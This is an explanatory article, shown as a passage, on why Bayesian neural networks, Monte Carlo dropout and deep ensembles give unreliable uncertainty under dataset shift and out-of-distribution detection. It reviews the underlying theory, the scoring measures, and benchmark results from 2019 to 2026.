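# Why Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout struggle under dataset shift and in out-of-distribution detection

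## What Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout are meant to provide

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. It averages predictions over many weight settings and uses the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) imitates this with less computation. It runs one ordinary network many times on the same input, with random units switched off each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the Bayesian treatment of networks to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. MC dropout appeared about twenty years later.

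Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout are meant to provide a model whose confidence drops when an input is unlike its training data. Ordinary classifiers do not offer this. Their last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which users often read as confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the problem with this reading. A function that fits the training data in a narrow range may keep rising outside that range, and far enough out the softmax assigns probability 1 to one class although no data point supports it. Averaging the softmax outputs of many plausible functions lowers that probability, because some of the functions rise far from the data and others fall. A post office that sorts letters by zip code could then pass the doubtful ones to a human.

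### Bayes' rule for weights

Let $w$ stand for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for a training set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution placed on the weights before any data arrive, usually an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$ on input $x$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights that takes the training data into account:

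$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\; p(w)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\; p(w')\, dw'}$$

The numerator is large for weight settings that fit the training labels well and that the prior considers plausible. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all possible settings, so that the posterior has a total probability of one. For a new input $x$, the prediction is the Bayesian model average:

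$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of different weight settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this averaging, called marginalisation, is what makes a method Bayesian. They argue that it matters particularly for neural networks because many quite different weight settings fit the same training set, and a method that picks one leaves out the predictions of the others.

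Nobody can compute either integral for a network of useful size. There is no closed formula, because the output depends on the weights through many layers of nonlinear functions. Evaluating the integrals on a grid is also impractical. With ten values per weight, a grid has $10^d$ points for $d$ weights, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2023 review, puts modern architectures at millions or even billions of weights. Drawing weights at random from the prior would not help much either. *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) explains that the regions that dominate the average take up a vanishing fraction of the space as the number of dimensions grows, so nearly every random draw would miss them. According to the same paper, the posterior probably has many peaks, so a method can find one good region and still represent the whole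 posterior poorly.

### Ways around the integral

The simplest approximation replaces the average over weight settings with the single setting that has the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for every setting, so finding the MAP solution only requires maximising $\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w)$. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. This penalty is called weight decay, and ordinary training with it finds roughly the MAP solution. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) therefore treats ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that collapses the whole posterior onto a single point.

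Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and width of each Gaussian so that the product of the Gaussians is as close as possible to the true posterior. At prediction time, the program draws weights from the Gaussians and averages the outputs. This method doubles the number of parameters to learn and cannot represent correlations between weights.

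Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting, and practitioners normally turn it off for prediction. For MC dropout, Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran each input through the network $T$ times, drawing a new random set of units to zero each time. They took the mean of the $T$ outputs as the prediction and their variance as a sign of uncertainty. They also derived the procedure as approximate Bayesian inference, which gave it its name and much of its appeal. Any network already trained with dropout can supply these estimates without further training.

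Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is designed to sample from the true posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a number of steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. Repeating this produces a chain of recorded positions, which follow the true posterior if the chain runs long enough. The algorithm needs only slopes and ratios of the density, so it never has to compute the posterior's unknown denominator. However, HMC requires a lot of computation. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) needed several hours on eight data-centre graphics processors even for small networks on small images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors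 Really Like?* (2021) therefore recommends HMC for studying posteriors but not for practical use.

A deep ensemble is several networks with the same architecture, trained separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) started each network from different random weights, shuffled its training data differently, and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. They used five networks by default. The computation needed for both training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of networks.

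Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian, which affects how to interpret most comparisons in this field. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed them as an alternative to BNNs. They pointed out that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and settles on the best single candidate as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble keeps combining models, which helps when none of them is right. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian model average, and often a good one. The usual explanation, which Gillis and Trappenberg's survey takes from 2020 work by Fort and colleagues, is that separate training runs reach different peaks of the posterior, while mean-field variational inference and MC dropout stay around one peak. On this view, when ensembles outperform variational BNNs, the result is evidence for better Bayesian averaging,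 whereas on the older view it is evidence against using BNNs at all.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A blurred photograph may not contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog, and more photographs of the same quality will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for finding unfamiliar inputs, such as a giraffe shown to a pet classifier, because a blurred cat is ambiguous but still an ordinary input.

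The usual way to separate them relies on Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which measures in bits how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much we expect to learn about the label by finding out which model is correct, and it is zero exactly when all the models make the same prediction.

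Suppose two models classify an input with two possible classes, and one predicts (0.9, 0.1) while the other predicts (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both models predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell whether the models were confident but disagreed or were both uncertain. If both models predict (0.9, 0.1), the total falls to 0.47 bits with no epistemic part. This is harmless on a familiar input, but BNNs should prevent it when the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data.

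The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a convention. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but object to the interpretation. If a learner considers every probability of class 1 from 0 to 1 equally likely, one would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible, but the formula gives about 0.28 bits. A learner that has narrowed the options to "certainly class 1" or "certainly class 0" gets a full bit, although it arguably knows more. Wimmer and colleagues also note that the aleatoric term averages over the learner's own beliefs, which may be wrong, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real noise in the data. Ensembles add a practical difficulty because five or ten members cover only a few of the possible predictions.

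*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators do little better than chance once the data contain a non-trivial amount of aleatoric uncertainty, which suggests some caution about success on clean image collections. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty. It cites a difficulty from related work: a large network's weights can remain uncertain even after the data have determined the function they compute, and this uncertainty has no effect on predictions. Mutual information can still be a useful warning signal, but a low value is less reassuring than the word "epistemic" suggests.

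### Two kinds of shift

"Dataset shift" covers two situations that require different behaviour from a model. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested them separately in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ differs between training and use, but the relation of input to label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A photograph of a ship with added noise still shows a ship, so the model should still label it as one. If accuracy falls, confidence should fall by the same amount so that the model stays calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct.

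An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. In most experiments, it belongs to a class that the model does not have. A classifier of animals and vehicles cannot correctly label a picture of a house number, so its uncertainty should be high enough for a threshold to catch the input. Whether a dataset serves as OOD data or as covariate shift depends on the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers, which is covariate shift because both collections have the classes 0 to 9. Ovadia and colleagues used the same collection of house numbers, SVHN, as OOD data for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten animal and vehicle classes.

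A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. In the study by Ovadia and colleagues, it gave the highest entropy on house numbers of the methods they tried on CIFAR-10, which is the desired result in an OOD test. But temperature scaling's calibration got markedly worse as familiar images were more strongly corrupted. A method can also do well on calibration and fail at OOD detection, because a test of calibration under noise and blur never includes inputs that have no correct label.

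OOD detection also lacks a general definition of which inputs are OOD. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) count any point that is unlikely under the training distribution or outside its support, but they do not claim that this settles the question. They observe that nobody can prove a detector works without some definition. In practice, researchers choose a second dataset and measure how well a model tells it apart from the first, so a good result only shows that the model can separate those two datasets.

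### How researchers keep score

Four measures recur in the experiments. The negative log-likelihood is $-\log p(y_n \mid x_n)$, the penalty for assigning a low probability to the label that turned out to be correct, averaged over the test set. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p(k \mid x_n) - \mathbf{1}(k = y_n)\big)^2$$

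for $K$ classes, where $\mathbf{1}(k = y_n)$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and both mix calibration with how informative the predictions are.

Log-likelihood can be too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, and the Brier score can be too insensitive to them. Suppose a rare label occurs in a two-class problem after one model gave it a probability of 1 in 100 and another gave it 1 in 10,000. The log-likelihood penalties are 4.6 and 9.2 (with natural logarithms), so a few extreme cases can dominate an average. The Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, so the hundredfold difference in probability barely changes the score.

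Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the predictions into bins $B_s$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

If a model is 90% confident on a hundred images and gets seventy right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.2. ECE is popular largely because it is easy to understand, but its value depends on the choice of bins, and it is not a proper scoring rule. With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every input has an ECE of zero, even though its predictions do nothing to distinguish the classes. ECE is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy.

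The standard measure for OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, and a model can have a high AUROC even if its confidence values are absurd. It also doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are in use. A detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones would look respectable on a benchmark, but if one input in a thousand is OOD, it raises about 110 false alarms for each correct one.

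### The hope, and the complaints against it

The case for BNNs rests on the intuition that many curves can pass close to the same points but spread apart where there are no points. If the posterior contains many such functions, they will agree on familiar inputs, where the data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning state that using BNNs for OOD detection depends on this assumption. Some Bayesian models satisfy it, including certain Gaussian processes, which have no weights and put probabilities directly on functions. Izmailov and colleagues describe a similar motive for using BNNs under covariate shift: several explanations usually remain possible for an unusual input, and averaging over them should give a less confident prediction than any single one.

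Training does not guarantee that a BNN's predictions will spread out away from the training data. The usual loss functions reward correct probabilities on inputs that resemble the training set but do not directly control predictions elsewhere, where the spread comes from the prior and the architecture. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) finds "little guarantee" that a Gaussian prior on the weights of a deep network implies meaningful uncertainty away from the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly warned in 2016 that the quality of a BNN's uncertainty depends on how crude the approximation is and whether the prior is right, and that even an exact Bayesian average need not be robust to a change of domain.

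Critics make four complaints about Bayesian neural networks (BNNs). BNNs are difficult to train because they have more parameters than ordinary networks and learn more slowly. Their predictions are sensitive to the prior over weights, which people choose mostly for convenience. They scale poorly because the methods that approximate the true posterior most closely are practical only for small networks. They also fail under distribution shift, the situation people wanted them for.

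A better approximation should help if mean-field variational inference or MC dropout covers too little of the posterior, but if the posterior itself makes bad predictions on unfamiliar inputs, a better approximation will just reproduce them more accurately. Evidence from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) suggests that the posterior itself can be at fault. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, networks sampled with HMC did better than large deep ensembles in a range of evaluations but were less robust to distribution shift than conventionally trained networks.

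## The 2019 benchmark under dataset shift and the comparisons that followed

Much of the numerical evidence on approximate Bayesian methods under dataset shift goes back to the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. Earlier studies had measured uncertainty on inputs entirely unlike the training data, but the group knew of no large comparison that degraded familiar inputs step by step.

The 2019 benchmark compared seven ways of getting class probabilities. The baseline was a plain network's softmax output, and the second method applied temperature scaling to it. The other five were MC dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and two variants that need less computation, last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference, which confine the randomness to the final layer. On photographs, the stochastic methods averaged 128 random samples per prediction.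 An automated search chose settings such as the learning rate and the dropout rate by log-likelihood on held-out data, except on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The simplest test in the 2019 benchmark used handwritten digits from MNIST that were rotated or moved sideways. The photograph tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For text, models were trained on newsgroup posts about ten topics and tested on posts about ten others, and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Another test used 37 million records of online advertisements, where the task is to predict whether a user clicks, and categorical entries were replaced with random ones at an adjustable rate. The last test used DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and sixty unknown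 ones.

### What the scores were

For every method, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell as the shift increased. The table shows median scores over the shifted versions of three datasets. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet negative log-likelihood | ImageNet ECE | Ad clicks Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
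| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 2.912 | 0.102 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 2.837 | 0.072 | 0.391 |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 3.046 | 0.043 | 0.373 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 2.446 | 0.032 | 0.366 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | not run | not run | not run | 0.512 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 2.858 | 0.071 | 0.379 |
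| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 3.504 | 0.106 | 0.396 |

The published tables have two quirks that matter to anyone reusing these numbers. The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, which would limit the score to 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The printed values must therefore be undivided sums, which run from 0 to 2. The quartiles of the CIFAR-10 log-likelihood are also in reverse order. For the plain network, the 25th percentile row has 2.356 and the 75th has 0.578. The reversal doesn't affect the medians.

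The deep ensemble has the best Brier score on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, its median score is 30% lower than the plain network's, and MC dropout's is 18% lower. On ImageNet, the ensemble's advantage shrinks to 9%, and MC dropout does worse than the plain network.

MC dropout's ImageNet results depend on the measure. Its calibration error is less than half the plain network's (0.043 against 0.102), but its Brier score and log-likelihood are both worse, at the quartiles as well as the median. It is also better calibrated than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but temperature scaling and last-layer dropout both have better Brier scores. Ovadia and colleagues leave this out when they write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods.

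A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains how this can happen:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

The uncertainty term depends only on how common each label is, so it is the same for every method. Reliability measures miscalibration, and resolution measures how far the predictions for individual images differ from the overall label frequencies. ECE is not identical to the reliability term, but the likely explanation is that dropout gave the network suitably low confidence and also made it worse at telling the classes apart. Part of the loss may come from a dropout rate not tuned for ImageNet.

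In the click data, about a quarter of the ads received a click, so a baseline model that ignored its inputs and always predicted a 25% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.375. The plain network's median score of 0.385 is worse than this baseline, MC dropout's is about the same, and the ensemble's is slightly better. Temperature scaling made the plain network's score worse. When more than 60% of the entries were random, MC dropout overtook the ensemble.

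### Variational inference and the last-layer shortcut

Mean-field variational inference had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on unaltered digits but the best Brier score on heavily rotated or displaced ones. It was also the least confident on images of letters, which most of the other methods classified as digits with high confidence. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar but weaker. At the lower quartile of the corruptions, variational inference had a slightly worse Brier score than the plain network (0.250 against 0.243, where lower is better). At the upper quartile, its score of 0.604 was better than those of MC dropout (0.633) and the plain network (0.747).

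Ovadia and colleagues could not extend this success to larger problems, because variational networks are hard to train. Even for CIFAR-10, they had to make only one layer in each block random, remove a standard normalisation step, change the activation function and carefully tune the starting values. They reported no variational results for ImageNet and struggled to get the method working on their text model. On the ad-click data, the method scored 0.512 at all three quartiles, so scrambling more of the input made no difference. A model that always predicted "no click" with certainty would score about 0.5, so training had probably produced something close to that.

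Last-layer methods avoid much of this difficulty because they leave most of the network unchanged, but on shifted images they did little or no better than a plain network. Ovadia and colleagues describe both variants as worse than the plain network, although last-layer dropout is slightly ahead in their table on median Brier score (0.416 against 0.425 on CIFAR-10). On the newsgroup data, both variants gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network.

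The probable reason is that only the last layer is random. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer turns those features into class scores. If blur makes the fixed earlier layers turn a picture of a cat into features typical of a frog, every sampled last layer receives the same misleading features, and most will predict "frog". Two other results fit this explanation. Drawing more samples improved full dropout and full variational inference but barely changed the results of the last-layer methods. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a more flexible Bayesian model, did not help.

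Even the best method, the ensemble, was far from dependable on the DNA test. On a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct less than 65% of the time. Any prediction for an unknown bacterium counts as an error, so a good method would have given those predictions low confidence.

### Whether an ensemble adds anything that a larger network lacks

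An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so it might have done better only because of its size. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in their plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty, so an ensemble can use considerably less compute than the default of ten requires.

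Averaging also has a mathematical guarantee in its favour. Let $B$ be the undivided Brier score, $f$ the prediction of one member and $\bar f$ the average prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[B(f)] - B(\bar f) = \text{Var}(f)$$

where the expectation and the variance run over the members, and the variance is summed over the classes. The ensemble therefore scores better than its average member by exactly the amount of disagreement. Suppose one model predicts (0.9, 0.1), another predicts (0.1, 0.9), and the first class is correct. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, with a mean of 0.82, while the averaged prediction (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. The difference of 0.32 is the variance. This holds on familiar and shifted inputs alike, but it compares the ensemble only with its own members.

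*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well. It matched an ensemble of four medium-sized networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, both on the CIFAR-10 test set (0.084) and on a newly collected version of it (0.210). The ensemble and the wide network also improved on a single medium-sized network for much the same images, with a correlation between their image-by-image gains of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

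They extended the comparison to 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. When error on the shifted test set is plotted against error on the ordinary one, single networks fall near a line. Ensembles and MC dropout fall near the same line. An ensemble does better on shifted data, but only by as much as its better score on the ordinary test set would predict.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensemble members disagree because an input is unfamiliar. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but the amount of disagreement was nearly the same when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally unsure. The extra disagreement therefore accompanied each member's own loss of confidence and gave little separate information about the shift. By contrast, the predictions of exact Bayesian inference in a simpler setting varied more on shifted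 inputs even after a similar adjustment. This difference weakens the argument that ensemble members can stand in for samples from the posterior, though it does not settle whether an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian average in a looser sense.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Ovadia and colleagues showed that one way of enlarging a network did not reproduce the ensemble's advantage. Abe and colleagues showed that a single network that matches the ensemble on familiar data will usually match it on shifted data too. They concede that such a network is not always easy to train, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance. All their shifted images belonged to known classes, so their results provide little evidence about detecting new ones.

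### Shifts that nobody made artificially

Blur and random tokens are easy to produce, but the data in a hospital or a nature reserve changes in other ways. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise eye disease from 35,126 retina scans taken in the United States. They then tested them on 2,929 scans from India, taken with different equipment from a different group of patients.

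Their test imitates a clinic in which the model passes its most uncertain cases to a doctor and classifies the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, its performance on the remaining cases should improve as it passes on more. The table gives the AUC, the percent chance that the model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one.

| Method | US scans, no referral | Indian scans, no referral | Indian scans, 50% referred | Indian scans, 70% referred |
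|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| MC dropout | 91.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Three variational networks | 85.4 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Without referral, every method has a higher overall AUC on the Indian scans than on the American ones, so a hospital that checked only that figure would conclude that the shift was harmless. With referral, the plain network, MC dropout and the ensemble all deteriorate sharply, because they made damaging mistakes on some of the scans they were most certain about. Mean-field variational inference, the weakest method in the table on the American scans, still performs well.

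MC dropout's failure looks milder when measured by accuracy. Referring 70% of the Indian scans raised its accuracy on the rest from 86.8% to 88.2%, so selecting scans by its uncertainty was slightly better than selecting them at random. Variational inference improved from 84.1% to 92.7%. Accuracy and AUC can disagree because AUC depends on how the remaining diseased and healthy eyes rank against each other, and a few confident errors can lower it considerably once the uncertain scans have been referred.

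The ranking reversed in a second experiment, where Band and colleagues trained on American scans with at most moderate disease and tested on severe cases. MC dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the cases, while the plain network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Mean-field variational inference did worse than the plain network. A hospital could not have used the results from one shift to choose the best method for the other.

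Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of tasks in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, using six datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in practice. One task is to identify 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs from new locations, and another is to classify land use in satellite images from later years. They built both ordinary deep ensembles and ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks, such as several networks with MC dropout.

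On the image classification tasks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single approximations, even when all members started from the same pretrained network with only their last layers initialized differently. Making the members Bayesian improved the results only slightly. The accuracy of variational inference again depended on the task. Most versions were about as accurate as the plain network on camera trap and satellite images but significantly less accurate on microscope images of cells, a task with 1,139 classes.

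Seligmann and colleagues got different results on text, where they adapted DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments and predict the star ratings of product reviews. Ensembles did not improve accuracy. The group suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that training led them all to the same peak of the posterior. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method on both tasks, though on the reviews it was more overconfident than the plain network. MC dropout was the least accurate on toxic comments, and was no more accurate than the plain network at any dropout rate the group tried. Both tasks used the same language model, so these results may not hold for others.

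The study also used a signed version of ECE, which adds up accuracy minus confidence without taking absolute values, so overconfidence gives a negative number and underconfidence a positive one. With this measure, the study found that ensembling mainly lowers confidence. That helps an overconfident network, but several ensembles of already well-calibrated networks became underconfident. Ensembles may therefore get some of their credit for good calibration under shift because ordinary networks are usually overconfident.

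On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the predictions of single networks with MC dropout were closer to those from HMC samples than the deep ensemble's predictions were. Seligmann and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how faithfully these samples represent the true posterior. Still, the result suggests that a method can be closer to the posterior without performing better under shift, which complicates the view that ensembles do better because they are closer to it.

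### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, but the ranking of methods for image classifiers has held up. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg describe variational networks as weaker than ensembles under shift and say that MC dropout underestimates uncertainty on OOD inputs. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports a general view that ensembles and Laplace methods beat MC dropout on calibration. A Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Gaussian around a network's weights after training, and applying it only to the last layer adds very little computation. The paper cites a 2021 result by Daxberger and colleagues that this last-layer version matches the calibration of deep ensembles. Seligmann and colleagues, however, found that it was well calibrated on the camera-trap images but significantly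 less accurate than the other methods on satellite and cell images.

The most favourable recent result for BNNs concerns small training sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares a plain network with a BNN, each trained on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits. It tests whether each model can tell digits from pictures of clothing and from three collections of unfamiliar characters. The BNN averaged the predictions of 500 sampled networks, and both models used the entropy of the prediction to flag unfamiliar inputs.

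With 500 digits, the plain network's AUROC averaged 0.47 over the four collections, slightly worse than guessing, while the BNN's averaged 0.86. This comparison overstates the BNN's advantage in detection, because the BNN was also much better at the basic task (92.6% accuracy against 84.2%). With 5,000 digits, the accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, but the BNN still had a large advantage in detection. On clothing, for example, its AUROC was 0.94 against 0.79.

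The choice of warning signal also mattered. An alternative to entropy is the distance between an input's class scores and those of the nearest training examples. With 500 digits, using this distance raised the plain network's average AUROC to 0.86, matching the BNN's entropy without Bayesian averaging. With 5,000 digits, the BNN's entropy was again ahead, at 0.96 against 0.92.

Raina and Schmah also trained both models on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With entropy as the score, the BNN's advantage shrank to about one percentage point or less. The BNN's mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, did far worse than the plain network's entropy, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.96 respectively on pictures of textures. The study supports averaging over weights when data are scarce, but it does not show that a BNN is the best way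 to do so, because it included no deep ensemble.

MC dropout detected OOD brain signals better than a deep ensemble or a plain network on two of three datasets in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained classifiers to tell which movement a person was making or imagining from electrical activity at the scalp. They trained on three of four classes, treated the fourth as OOD, and repeated this for every class and participant. MC dropout's median AUROC on the three datasets was 0.597, 0.737 and 0.679, compared with 0.542, 0.580 and 0.686 for a deep ensemble of five networks and 0.547, 0.545 and 0.665 for a plain network.

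MC dropout was significantly better overall than each of the other six methods, but an AUROC of 0.597 means that a familiar movement gets a higher uncertainty score than an unfamiliar one in about 40% of pairs. Mulder and colleagues attribute the weak results to noise, which makes the classifier's predictions uncertain even for many familiar signals, so unfamiliar ones are hard to tell apart by their uncertainty. Methods based on distance or density, several of which work well on photographs, often performed close to chance. MC dropout also detected unfamiliar movements more reliably for participants whose familiar movements it classified well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in the largest dataset. Abe and colleagues found a similar pattern in images, where performance on familiar data largely predicted performance under shift.

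Classification benchmarks don't cover models that predict a quantity. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared twelve methods, including a variational BNN, MC dropout and a deep ensemble, on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. The hardest shifts tested models on conditions that appeared rarely or never in their training data. For example, a model trained on the strength of concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete.

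Under these shifts, the average share of true values inside the intervals fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always gave an interval. A statistical test found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked, but with seven datasets it could detect only fairly large differences. The twelfth method gave no interval for 85% of cases, and in the rest its intervals contained close to 95% of the true values.

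The study's neural networks used the usual activation function, which makes their predictions continue in straight lines far from the training data, so an ensemble signals unfamiliar conditions only if its members' lines happen to diverge. Lawal and colleagues found that ensembles tended to give wider intervals where their errors were larger, but the intervals were still too narrow. Improvements from tuning, measured on held-out training data, predicted improvements under mild shift but had almost no relation to those under the hardest shifts (a rank correlation of 0.04). An engineer without data from the new conditions therefore has little basis for choosing a prior width or dropout rate that will work there.

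## Monte Carlo dropout: a spread that more data does not shrink

The argument by Gal and Ghahramani that MC dropout is approximate Bayesian inference begins with the masks, the random patterns of dropped units. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting all the weights on its outgoing connections to zero, so a random mask amounts to a random choice of weights. Let $M$ be the trained weight matrix of one layer and $z$ a list of zeros and ones in which each entry is 0 with probability $p$, the dropout rate. A single run of the network uses the weights

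$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad P(z_j = 0) = p$$

Taken over all possible masks, this gives a probability distribution over weights, $q(w)$. Training adjusts $M$, while $p$ usually stays fixed.

The next step treats $q$ as a stand-in for the posterior. Variational inference measures the mismatch between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of the logarithm of $q$ divided by the posterior. The posterior's denominator is the same for every $q$, so minimising the divergence amounts to minimising

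$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term is small when the sampled weights explain the labels, and the second is small when $q$ stays close to the prior.

Dropout training approximately minimises this objective. Drawing one random mask for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, which is the usual dropout loss. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of $M$, plus terms that don't involve $M$. After division by $n$, the objective is

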